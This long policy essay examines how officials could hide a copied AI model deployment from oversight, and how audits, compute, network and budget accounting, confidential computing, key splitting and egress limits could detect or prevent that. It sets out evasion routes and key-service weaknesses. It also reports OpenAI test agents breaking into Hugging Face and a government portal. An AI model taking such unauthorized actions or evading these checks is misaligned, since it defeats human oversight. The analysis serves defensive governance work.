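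The Barrier Removal Board could not waive custody rules if Congress wrote them into the statute itself. Section 1513 leaves the rules to the secretary, who can lawfully write a weak framework. Congress could instead bar the department from spending money on any deployment that is not on the register. Finance staff would then have a legal reason to refuse an invoice for an unexplained server. But the Boland Amendment also limited spending, and North paid for his aircraft with outside money. A faction could pay for a server the same way.

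Congress also has to make officials comply. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) describes lawmakers' frustration that the Pentagon has not used the powers they gave it. Field notes that the Senate's version restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. This penalty is modest, but it would affect officials sooner than a lawsuit would.

Notifying the legislature is easier and would work best if the notice came from two sources. In Iran-Contra, committee members suspected the truth but had only the White House's word to check it against. If the agency and the vendor each had to report every delivery of weights directly to the committees, both would have to lie to keep a purchase secret. But the vendor could not report copies that the agency made itself on an isolated network. The committees would also have to act on what they learned, which is less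 likely if the president's party controls them. Sending the notice to the leaders of both parties would at least prevent one party from hiding it.

The third-party auditor could check the copies that a vendor can't see. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, is a reasonable candidate because the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a fifteen-year term. An accounting firm chosen and paid by the agency would be a poor choice. The auditor would need to visit without warning, read the logs and report to Congress without first clearing the findings with the department. Because audits would give more people access to sensitive sites, the auditors should be able to inspect the register and the machines but not copy the weights.

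An auditor who only reports would leave *w* at two, but would make the exception more likely to become known. If the law also required the auditor's consent to every exception, *w* would rise to three. The department would resist this strongly during a war, since an outsider could then delay a lawful deployment. A workable compromise might let the department start an urgent deployment at once if it tells the auditor the same day and the auditor can order a halt.

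The statute is the most important of the three remedies because an agency can waive notices and audits that only its contract requires. All three work only if someone has entered the copy in the register. An auditor could visit every listed machine and find the paperwork in order while the faction ran its own copy in an unlisted building.

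## How could undeclared AI deployments be found?

To find an unregistered copy, an auditor has to compare an agency's declarations with records that others keep, such as the chip seller's invoices, the network operator's traffic logs and the finance office's accounts. A mismatch may be a clerical error, but it gives the auditor something to investigate. The comparison works only if the declarations are fairly complete, and American experience suggests that even honest agencies struggle to declare everything they use.

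### What American agencies have to declare

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21, currently requires most federal agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year, send the list to OMB and post a public version. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) adds that the list must include projects in development, pilots, working systems and recently retired ones, whether the agency or a contractor built them. Agencies may leave an entry out of the public version if disclosure law allows, but not to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

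Agencies can report 20 common kinds of use collectively, including drafting documents, summarising long reports and searching the agency's own information. An office that used AI to search its files for political opponents might report this as searching the agency's own information. That would break the rules, because any "high-impact" use needs its own entry. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, but the agency itself judges whether its use meets this definition.

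OMB's latest combined inventory, published in April 2026, contains 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half (1,818) were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The rise from 1,757 to 3,611 is 105 per cent, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* gives 69 per cent, which implies a total of about 2,140 the year before. Brookings also notes that some entries have no identifier that would let researchers follow them from year to year, and that the inventories leave out AI deployed through DOGE.

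M-25-21 exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which have the most dangerous uses for AI, from the inventory. It also does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. The Defense Department does count its AI use cases, and its officials reported 378 as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's example of a use case is Maven, so one entry can cover that whole platform and every model running on it.

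Even a complete inventory of AI uses could miss copies of a model. Agencies have to describe the problem the AI is meant to solve, name the vendor and say whether the system has a formal security approval, but they do not have to report how many copies of the weights exist, which machines hold them or who administers those machines. If an office ran a second copy for a purpose it had already declared, its inventory entry would stay the same.

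M-25-21 mentions model weights mainly to promote sharing. Agencies must share the models they have developed or commissioned, including the weights, with the rest of the government unless a contract, a security risk or another exception prevents it. Sharing avoids paying twice for the same work, but it also increases the number of places from which someone could take a copy. Chief AI officers must ensure that their agencies inventory this custom-made code. The inventory would list the model but not necessarily every machine that holds it.

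### What auditors found missing

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), found that the agency's internal inventory of AI use cases was incomplete. In June 2025, the inventory listed 126 active use cases, including 65 that were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research. It omitted several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online, as well as the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities.

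The reasons for the omissions were mostly mundane. Officials knew about the rules but did not realise that they applied to contractors' AI, and those responsible for the ID.me contract did not know that the company used AI. The investigators found OMB's earlier instructions unclear, but said they might also have left tools out to avoid revealing them to people outside law enforcement. Other entries were added late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on an AI system to identify possible insider threats among its computer users, but it did not appear in the inventory until June 2025.

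Other agencies have similar gaps. The FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026 but later said it had approved 139, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The bureau says the additions will appear in the next annual inventory. The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first list only in March 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on small business programmes, says SBA officials could not explain why there had been none before. The SBA's inspector general then found that the list omitted a trial of Palantir software for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the trial a high-impact use, but the SBA's managers disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.

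These omissions do not look deliberate, but they make hidden deployments harder to detect. When many ordinary systems are missing from the inventories, one more missing system is weak evidence of concealment, and an official who has hidden a deployment can blame a paperwork error. Because inventories are submitted annually, an agency that starts a deployment just after submitting one can also leave it unreported for almost a year without breaking the reporting rule.

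### Compute accounting

Compute is the usual term for processing power. An auditor can begin by counting accelerators. Let *P* be the number that sellers recorded delivering to an agency and its contractors, *D* the number that inspectors found at declared sites, *S* the number in storage, and *R* the number that the owners resold, returned or scrapped. The number unaccounted for is

$$U = P - D - S - R$$

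If sellers recorded delivering 10,000 accelerators and the auditor can account for 9,984, then 16 are missing, enough for two servers. The auditor also needs serial numbers, because the totals can match even if inspectors counted some accelerators twice or somebody replaced missing ones with others.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, would use this method between countries. Chip makers and distributors would hand over their sales records for the previous few years. According to the proposal, these records should give some assurance even about secret state projects, since classified programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. This may be the most promising technical check for a small deployment, because one server uses very little electricity compared with a data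 centre but still has eight accelerators with serial numbers.

The count misses a faction that uses declared machines, so an auditor also has to check what the chips were doing. An agency with 800 accelerators has 576,000 accelerator-hours available in a 30-day month. If its job records account for 500,000 of them and its administrators say the chips were idle for the rest, power readings can test this claim, because a busy accelerator draws much more electricity than an idle one. But an unauthorized copy running all month on eight accelerators would use only 5,760 hours, or 1 per cent of the total, which would be easy to miss in the records of a busy site.

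*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that claims about all running instances of a model are hard to verify. Inspectors would probably need extensive access to data centres and tight security around the model's development to be confident that they knew of every instance.

### One server on a 100-megawatt site

An Nvidia H100 accelerator draws about 700 watts, so eight draw 5.6 kilowatts. The rest of the server and its cooling bring the total to roughly 10 kilowatts. On a site that draws 100 megawatts, its share is

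$$\frac{10\ \text{kW}}{100{,}000\ \text{kW}} = 0.0001 = 0.01\%$$

To detect undeclared servers from a site's electricity meter, an auditor has to subtract the power that the declared machines should have used, which nobody can estimate exactly. If the estimate is accurate to within 1 per cent, or one megawatt, the error could be as large as the consumption of 100 undeclared servers.

| Undeclared servers | Power | Share of a 100 MW site | Visible if the error is 1%? |
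| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 kW | 0.01% | No |
| 100 | 1 MW | 1% | Borderline |
| 1,000 | 10 MW | 10% | Yes |

Power data could expose a faction secretly running a large AI workforce to replace thousands of officials, but not a single copy used to compile a list of opponents. Metering each room or rack would help, because a server drawing 10 kilowatts would add 20 per cent to the consumption of a small office that normally draws 50 kilowatts. Somebody would still have to monitor that office's meter, and new air conditioning could cause a similar rise.

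Satellites have the same limitation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that facilities with the computing power of 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable, mainly from their separate buildings and cooling equipment. As the size threshold falls, finding every hidden facility becomes intractable. A server with eight H100s has 1,250 times less computing power than a 10,000-H100 facility. According to the paper, Epoch AI had used public records and satellite images to locate facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch concentrated on the largest and most visible sites, so the other 17 million or so chips are not necessarily hidden. But a researcher looking for one unauthorized server would have to distinguish it from millions of ordinary chips whose locations are not publicly known.

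Undeclared deployments may be easiest to find while they are being installed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines secret underwater sites with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. It finds that investigators would have a much better chance of detecting such a site during construction, when the builder needs pressure vessels from a small number of manufacturers and ships that lay power cables. Maintenance might still reveal a finished site. A server in an office is very different, but its purchase and delivery also involve outsiders, who may have no further contact with it once it is running.

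### Network accounting

A network operator can record which machines communicate, when, and how much data they exchange, even if the content is encrypted. Network accounting compares these records with the list of registered deployments. It can reveal both the copying of a model and its later use, which leave different signs.

Copying involves a large transfer. A file of one terabyte, about the size of a leading open model, takes roughly 13 minutes to cross a connection that carries ten gigabits a second. A monthly review would find the transfer long after it had finished. An immediate alarm is better, but routine backups also move terabytes, so the auditor needs a list of expected transfers or the staff will soon ignore the alarms. (A limit on outgoing data would slow the transfer down, which is a separate defence.)

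Running a model can produce much less network traffic. An analyst who sends it 1,000 documents a day, each of ten kilobytes, transmits only ten megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. That volume would attract no attention, so the auditor has to look at which machines are involved. An unregistered machine that queries an intelligence database all night would stand out, as would office computers that regularly contact an AI service the agency has not bought. Regular scans can also list the machines attached to a network, and the auditor can compare that list with the equipment register.

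Network accounting finds nothing if the model runs on a separate machine that already holds the data. It also depends on who collects the traffic records. On a classified network, that would normally be the department's own administrators, and a faction might include one of them. Copying each record to an inspector outside the department as it is created would protect the records better, but the inspector would then hold a detailed map of secret activity.

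### Budget accounting

Government spending normally leaves records of Congress's appropriation, the contract, the invoice and the payment. These records can reveal AI that an agency forgot to declare. For example, the SBA's fraud trial was missing from the inventory, but federal contracting documents recorded the $300,000 deal with Palantir.

Searching contracts for "AI" can miss relevant ones. IRS procurement officials told GAO that their documents often describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology. Still, an official who had tested keyword searches thought they were feasible, and the IRS already owned software that could search the full text. As of May 2025, the agency had not examined thousands of documents and had no plans to check its existing contracts for AI.

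Spending totals are too imprecise to expose a small purchase. The IRS estimated that its two units that use AI most spent more than $58 million on it in fiscal 2024, and said that staff costs missing from its estimates could add over 30 per cent. A server that costs several hundred thousand dollars would be less than 1 per cent of the $58 million, and an office could record it as general computing equipment. An auditor would therefore have to examine individual invoices and ask what each machine was for.

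Cloud bills can be more informative. Many AI services charge by the token, so the bill records how much text the models processed. An auditor could compare the tokens billed with the agency's logged use. A large excess of billed tokens would suggest an undeclared use. If the faction rented accelerators and installed its own model, the bill would show hours of machine time instead of tokens.

Agencies may lose some of this billing evidence as they try to save money. ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* reports that an industry executive advised agencies to sign fixed-price contracts, and that GAO's chief scientist advised them to consider running open-weight models on their own machines. A fixed price may not change when use increases, and an agency that hosts an open-weight model gets no bill for tokens. Agencies that follow this advice will need usage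 logs to replace the billing records.

Classified annexes to public laws contain the details of much of the intelligence budget and part of the defence budget. Members of the responsible committees can read them, but an annex is likely to describe programmes rather than individual machines. The secretary of defense may also restrict reports on some especially sensitive programmes to the chair and the senior opposition member of each defence committee, who would then have to recognise an improper deployment without much help from their staff. A budget check would also miss a server bought with outside money, as North's aircraft were.

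### Which checks need a cooperative host?

Researchers have developed many of these methods for agreements between states, in which each country wants evidence that the other is not secretly building or running prohibited AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines methods that need permission from the host, meaning whoever controls the site, with others that do not. With the host's permission, inspectors can visit suspect sites and install cameras to detect the removal of chips. They can also check a building's design for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. Inspectors can use suppliers' records and satellite images without the host's permission.

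The last column below applies the methods to a much smaller target than most of this research considers, so its entries are inferred from the scale of the problem, not tested.

| Method | Must the host cooperate? | Value against one hidden server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite and infrared images | No | None |
| Chip sales records | No, but the sellers must | Fair, if investigators can trace serial numbers |
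| Electricity data | Not for the supplier's meter, but yes for meters on each rack | Poor on a large site, better in a small office |
| Inspections and cameras | Yes | Good, but only where inspectors can look |
| Workload records | Yes | Fair on declared machines, none elsewhere |
| Network records | Usually | Fair if the server is connected |
| Contracts and bills | Partly, since suppliers and banks have copies | Fair for individual invoices, poor for totals |
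| Whistleblowers | No | Good if somebody who knows comes forward |

Government agencies can fail to cooperate even with their own country's auditors, although domestic overseers should have an easier task than foreign inspectors because a court can order a search and a legislature can demand documents from a bank. Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, reports that four agencies gave GAO incomplete information during an 18-month audit and two did not engage with it. GAO could not establish whether the public's data had been protected. These were mostly civilian agencies, and DOGE was publicly known. An auditor asking about a deployment whose existence the government denies could expect less help.

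*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres separately from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can monitor them closely without seeing unrelated secrets. A government could apply this rule at home by confining its most powerful AI servers to a few inspected buildings. An accelerator anywhere else would then need an explanation, so even a single improper server would be much easier to recognise. The rule would need exceptions for laboratories, ships and other places that cannot depend on a distant data centre, and a faction could try to exploit one of these exceptions.

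### How quickly could anyone find it?

Finding the right server may still take longer than the faction needs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company did not find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI also did not learn of a June intrusion into an Australian government portal until August.

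These incidents are useful here only as examples of delay, because none involved officials hiding a deployment. A faction would probably try harder to conceal its activity, and government overseers would have less access to the machines than OpenAI had. Detection after a week would be too slow to stop a faction that needed a model for three days to prepare a list of people to arrest, but quick enough to interrupt a surveillance programme meant to run for years.

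### Forethought's proposals

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes that Congress require agencies to log their use of AI comprehensively, have software automatically report suspicious behaviour to an oversight body, reform the rules for national security whistleblowers, and give GAO more capacity to audit secret uses. Forethought thinks AI could be easier to audit than human staff, because a system can record its reasoning and actions as it works and other AI systems can search the records.

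The logs would also count as federal records, which agencies must preserve. This would be a real change from current National Archives guidance, under which using AI does not by itself create a record, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. Agencies must keep material they rely on for decisions or official business but can discard results they never used, and each agency must judge which material it has to keep. Under this guidance, an official who ran an improper search could claim it was only for personal convenience.

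Storing the logs would not cost much. According to the same FedScoop report, discounted AI deals covered over 3.4 million government users in May. If each user sent 20 requests a day and each exchange took up ten kilobytes, a day's logs would total about 680 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary disk drive. Agents that work for hours on their own would produce far more. Securing the logs and paying people to investigate their contents would cost more than storage.

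Secrecy is the harder objection, because a central archive of classified prompts would be a major target for foreign spies, much as the TeleMessage archive attracted a hacker. Keeping separate archives at each agency would limit the damage from one theft, but would leave the records with the people they are meant to restrain. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid vendors to retain any data, which would prevent those vendors from holding the records instead. As a compromise, each agency could keep its full logs and immediately send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each file. The outside body could later detect changes without reading the contents, though it could not tell whether the agency had logged everything.

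Mandatory logs cover an undeclared deployment only if the faction running it chooses to keep them, but logs from official systems could still expose it indirectly. If an office produced thousands of detailed assessments in a week with the same few staff, and the official model's logs contained no matching work, an auditor could ask which system had written them. Database logs might also show who had exported the records used in the assessments.

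Forethought suggests sending automatic flags to recipients such as the congressional committees or the court that reviews foreign intelligence surveillance. Both already handle classified material and are outside the agency's chain of command. The flagging software would need to be very accurate. If 3.4 million users each made one request a day and the software wrongly flagged one request in 10,000, investigators would receive 340 false alarms daily. Flagging only dangerous acts or unusually large searches would reduce that number but could miss an official who works slowly through small requests. The agency would also object that each flag could reveal an operation to people who would not otherwise know about it.

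A whistleblower could report an undeclared deployment that nothing else had flagged. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes whistleblowers and interviews as critical in the near future because they need no new technology. Forethought wants people in national security work to be able to speak to Congress. An intelligence employee with an urgent concern generally has to take it to an inspector general first and follow the agency head's directions before contacting the congressional intelligence committees. A direct route would help if the agency head was part of the faction behind the deployment. Agencies would object that this would expose secrets to more people, sometimes because an employee had misunderstood a lawful programme. Committee staff with security clearances could check reports privately, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

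This route also depends on someone knowing about the deployment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a network of many scattered sites would probably need many accomplices, any of whom might talk. A single server, however, may need only one administrator. The people who approved the purchase, delivered the equipment or granted access to the data might each know about only a small part of the deployment, so a report from one of them would be useful only if an auditor could quickly check the other parts.

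The Defense Department has few people for such work. Its office for responsible AI had filled three of ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The IRS suspended quality reviews of its inventory after losing staff. An auditor looking for secret systems would depend on the lists and contacts that such offices maintain, although finding such systems was neither body's job.

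Forethought accepts that some of its rules for government AI could slow adoption, and favours safeguards that do not significantly weaken a country against foreign competitors. Audits of purchases and access records meet that condition better than requiring every office to wait for permission. More money would let GAO hire the auditors, but would not make an agency answer their questions. If Congress gave GAO a reliable way to obtain records directly from chip sellers, cloud companies and banks, GAO could at least learn that a server existed before asking the agency what it was for.

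## Can stolen or copied weights be made useless?

An auditor looking for a hidden server starts after someone has copied the model, and may not finish before the faction uses it. Encryption could make the copy useless from the start. If a ministry stores the weights only in encrypted form, a thief needs the key as well as the file, and a 32-byte key is easier to guard than a terabyte file with backups in several places.

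Encrypting a stored file is routine, but running an encrypted model is harder because a computer has to read the weights to calculate with them. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data without decrypting it, would avoid this problem in principle. However, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that it can slow calculations by a factor of up to 10,000. At that rate, an answer that normally takes one second would take almost three hours.

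The practical alternative is confidential computing, in which the machine decrypts the weights only inside a hardware-protected area that is meant to be unreadable even to the machine's administrators. An administrator could still copy the encrypted file but could not run it elsewhere.

### How an approved machine gets the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a complete design. (Pattern Labs is the security company now called Irregular.) It is a reference design rather than an account of a working product, and Anthropic described the technology as something it was researching and building. One intended use is close to a government's situation, because a developer could install a model on a customer's own hardware without giving the customer a readable copy. The main steps are:

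1. The model's owner encrypts the finished weights and puts the file in ordinary storage. The key goes to a key service, a guarded system that releases keys only under a written policy.
2. A machine starts a small program inside its protected area. The hardware stops everything outside the area from reading its memory, including the machine's own operating system, and disables the tools that engineers normally use to inspect a running program.
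3. The hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs a statement containing it. This is remote attestation. The program also creates a temporary pair of keys. The statement includes the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to the program, while the private key that opens such messages stays in protected memory.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those its policy allows. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
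5. The program opens this reply, decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts the model.

A large model runs on accelerators, which are separate from the machine's main processor, so the protection has to cover them too. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how NVIDIA's recent accelerators do this. Each chip contains a built-in key that proves its identity, and it runs only firmware (its internal control software) that NVIDIA has signed. Before the protected program uses an accelerator, it checks a statement that the accelerator has signed. The main processor and the accelerator then agree on a session key and encrypt everything that passes between them. The accelerator also locks its debugging port and closes the remote-management channels that could expose users' data.

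In NVIDIA's Hopper servers with eight accelerators, data travelled between the accelerators unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts those links, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that its latest generation, Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack of machines.

### What a thief would have at each stage

| Where the thief gets in | What the thief has | Can the thief run the model? |
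| --- | --- | --- |
| Training or test machines, before encryption | Plain weights | Yes, on any suitable hardware |
| Storage or backups | Encrypted file | Not without the key |
| The approved program | Code that contains no secrets | No |
| Network, during attestation | Signed statement and encrypted reply | No, because the private key stays in protected memory |
| Operating system of the running machine | Encrypted data going in and out | Not while the hardware protection holds |
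| Key service, with the right to edit its policy | The weights' key | Yes, with a copy of the encrypted file |
| An ordinary user's account | The model's answers | No, but distillation is possible |

The encrypted file still has some value to a thief. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later", in which the thief keeps the file until someone leaks the key or finds a way to break the encryption. A model that a rival can read only after five years may have lost most of its commercial value, but a faction that wants to sort telephone records might still find it good enough.

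The approved program is a more immediate weakness, because it has to read the weights and could leak them. Inspecting its source code only partly solves this, since whoever builds the program from that code could add something. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a reproducible build, in which several parties each build the program from the same source and check that the results are identical. If an inspector and the vendor both get the fingerprint that the ministry reports, the ministry did not change the program when building it.

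The policy also has to be kept up to date. If engineers replace an approved program because of a security flaw, the key service must stop accepting the old version. Otherwise, someone could run the old version and use the flaw to reach the weights.

### Tying the approval gate to the weights

Attestation can tie an authorization gate to the model itself rather than to one installation, much as a coded lock can be built into a nuclear weapon instead of its launcher. If the fingerprint covers the gate's code as well as the program that runs the model, the key service will release the key only to a machine that has the gate. If a faction copied the encrypted file to its own server and removed the gate, the fingerprint would no longer match and the server would not receive the key.

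The fingerprint has to cover the gate's settings too. If it covered only the code, a faction could run the genuine program with a quorum of one, or with five approvers it chose, and still pass the check. The list of approvers will change as people leave, so an outside body could sign each new list, and the program could reject any list without that signature.

The key service also gives auditors a record made when a deployment starts, which they otherwise lack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key. An auditor could then compare the log with the official register without searching buildings for servers, though the log would miss any copy that does not need the key. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected until someone needs to start the model. Because each accelerator can prove its identity, the policy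 could also limit the key to particular chips at declared sites.

A drone or an isolated command post may have no connection to a central key service. It would then need a local key service or a stored key, and whoever controls the device or site would have a better chance of obtaining the key.

### The cost in speed

Officials would have a defensible reason to turn off encryption if it slowed a model badly. NVIDIA claims on its developer site that encryption has "minimal performance overheads" on Blackwell GPUs.

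 Outside measurements vary widely.

| Measurement | Accelerator | Loss of output speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 (Hopper) | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 (Hopper) | 15% and 17%, for two models |
| Yin and Wang | B300 (Blackwell) | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 (Blackwell) | 1–3% when well configured, 30–40% with some standard software |

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger figures than the table does, at 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, because it divides the difference in speed by the slower, confidential speed, while the table divides it by the normal speed. Users also waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first word of an answer.

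The calculations hardly slow down. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that a B300 multiplied large tables of numbers, the main work of running a model, at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. The delay comes from encrypting the traffic between the main processor and the accelerator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a delay of about 12 microseconds for each command the processor sends. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for every step of the answer, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay.

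Most of the large losses therefore seem fixable. In one case, Yin and Wang recovered 57 per cent of the lost speed by changing a single setting, and they cut the time to load a model from 287 seconds to 8.4 by using a different loading program. Yin and Wang work for Phala, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. Both companies have a commercial interest in confidential computing, so the most favourable results deserve some caution. However, Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that the loss was modest even on older accelerators.

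If each server lost 15 per cent of its capacity, a ministry would need about 118 servers to do the work of 100. That is a noticeable expense for a large service but a weak reason to leave a dangerous model unprotected. However, none of these measurements shows that the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assume it is secure, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests without enabling Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine.

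### Dividing the key among several people

A key service could require three of five officials to approve each release of the key. But if that rule is only a setting, an administrator who can change the setting can remove the rule. Dividing the key itself is stronger, because changing a setting then can't release the key without enough of the pieces.

The standard method comes from Adi Shamir, whose *How to Share a Secret* (1979) showed how to divide a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them rebuild it and *k* − 1 reveal nothing. When *k* is 2, the method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through a single point.

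Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three officials should be able to recover it. The calculation uses arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope between 0 and 10, in this case 3, and draws the line

$$f(x) = 7 + 3x \pmod{11}$$

The secret is the value at *x* = 0. The officials receive the values at 1, 2 and 3:

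$$f(1)=10,\qquad f(2)=13\equiv 2,\qquad f(3)=16\equiv 5$$

The first two officials can together calculate the slope as 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from the first share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third officials get the slope from 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from the second share gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. The first and third shares differ by 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is again 7.

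Working alone, the first official knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10 modulo 11. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, or any other number up to 10 with a matching slope. Because every slope was equally likely, every secret is still equally likely. A faster computer would not help the official, because the share alone contains no information about the secret.

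A real key is far too large for arithmetic modulo 11, so the scheme uses a prime number bigger than any possible key. For a quorum of three, it replaces the line with a curve that takes three points to determine:

$$f(x)=s+a_1x+a_2x^2 \pmod p$$

where *s* is the secret, *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are random, and *p* is the prime. With five shares, the ministry could lose any two and still recover the key, and a thief who stole two would learn nothing.

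### Where the shares come together

The officials have to combine their shares of the decryption key to start the model. If they do this on an administrator's laptop, the administrator can save the complete key and later decrypt any copy of the encrypted weights without the officials. Nobody would need to change a rule or forge an approval.

The key should therefore exist only inside protected memory. Each official would check the machine's signed statement and encrypt their share of the key so that only the approved program can read it. The program would combine the shares to decrypt the weights, then erase the key when it shuts down. Each official would need to run the check on a trustworthy device, since a device the administrator controls could display a false result.

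Creating the key involves the same risk, because whoever generates and divides it sees all of it. The protected program can also generate and divide the key. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require a key service inside the protected area, so that the key never leaves it. They acknowledge that such a service is hard to build, partly because some protected areas have no permanent storage.

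When an official leaves, the remaining holders can replace the shares without changing the key. In the example, adding a second line with the value 0 at *x* = 0, such as 4*x*, turns the shares 10, 2 and 5 into 3, 10 and 6. The secret is still 7, but combining an old share with a new one no longer reveals it. Two old shares still do, so the holders have to destroy their old shares. Re-encrypting the weights with a new key would not protect a file stolen earlier, because the old key still opens it.

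Dividing the key controls who can start a deployment, but once the model is running, the authorization gate has to control individual commands. Dividing the key also means that if a power failure at three in the morning stops a system that an armed force needs, the system cannot restart until a quorum of key holders approves. The ministry could let the same machine restart without new approvals, but it would then have to store the key somewhere, and anyone who could reach it could bypass the quorum.

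### Limits on outgoing data

Developers need plain weights in some places, such as the machines on which they train a model. There, a limit on outgoing data can give the defenders time. It uses the size of the weights against the thief. For a file of *W* bytes and a connection limited to *r* bits per second, the transfer takes

$$t=\frac{8W}{r}$$

seconds. One terabyte at 10 megabits per second takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

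| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1 TB to leave |
| --- | --- |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025 as part of its stronger security for Claude Opus 4. It called them preliminary and gave no figure for the permitted rate. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests someone is taking the weights. Anthropic expects eventually to set the limits low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to get the weights out before anyone noticed. Setting the limits also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

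A low limit on outgoing data need not interfere with a service that produces text. If 1,000 officials each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the answers use 1.6 megabits per second. Images, video and off-site backups need much more, and every exception for them gives a thief a faster way to copy the weights out. The limit also has to apply to all connections together, since ten connections at 10 megabits per second each could transfer the weights in less than a day.

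The nine days are useful only if somebody examines the traffic during that time. A thief could also send out a less precise version of the weights, which would be half the size and take under five days, or avoid the network by carrying out a disk. A faction inside the ministry might have no reason to move the file out, because it could run the second copy on another machine in the same building, behind the same limit.

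### When the faction controls the site

Confidential computing is designed on the assumption that the people who run the machines may be hostile. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls every computer, network and storage system outside the protected area. This is the right starting point for defending against a faction that owns the building, but such a faction also has unlimited physical access to the hardware.

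Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated several protections of this kind. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA says its design covers "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a device that listens to the connection between the processor and the accelerator, but not "sophisticated physical attacks". That limit may be reasonable for a company renting machines from a large cloud provider, whose guards and cameras make such an attack risky. The faction would not face that risk in a building it owns, because the guards there would work for it.

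The machine's owner also controls equipment that the attestation does not cover. Yin and Wang note that on B300 servers the host runs the switches connecting the accelerators, and that a customer cannot yet verify the software controlling them. The links are encrypted, so this does not by itself expose the weights, but an outside approver who receives a valid attestation has not checked the whole machine.

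Inspectors could reduce the physical risk by sealing the servers, watching them with cameras and visiting without warning. The approvers could also require the protected machines to be kept in a building the ministry does not run. A determined faction with specialists might still succeed, but it would need more people and time than an administrator copying an unencrypted file.

### When the faction runs the key service

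A faction that controls the key service may be able to decrypt the weights without tampering with the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this danger for a key service in the model owner's cloud account. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account can make a simple policy change that gives them permission to decrypt. The cloud company could also bypass the policy, because it runs the system that enforces it. In either case, one party could decrypt the weights alone, even if the encryption has no flaws.

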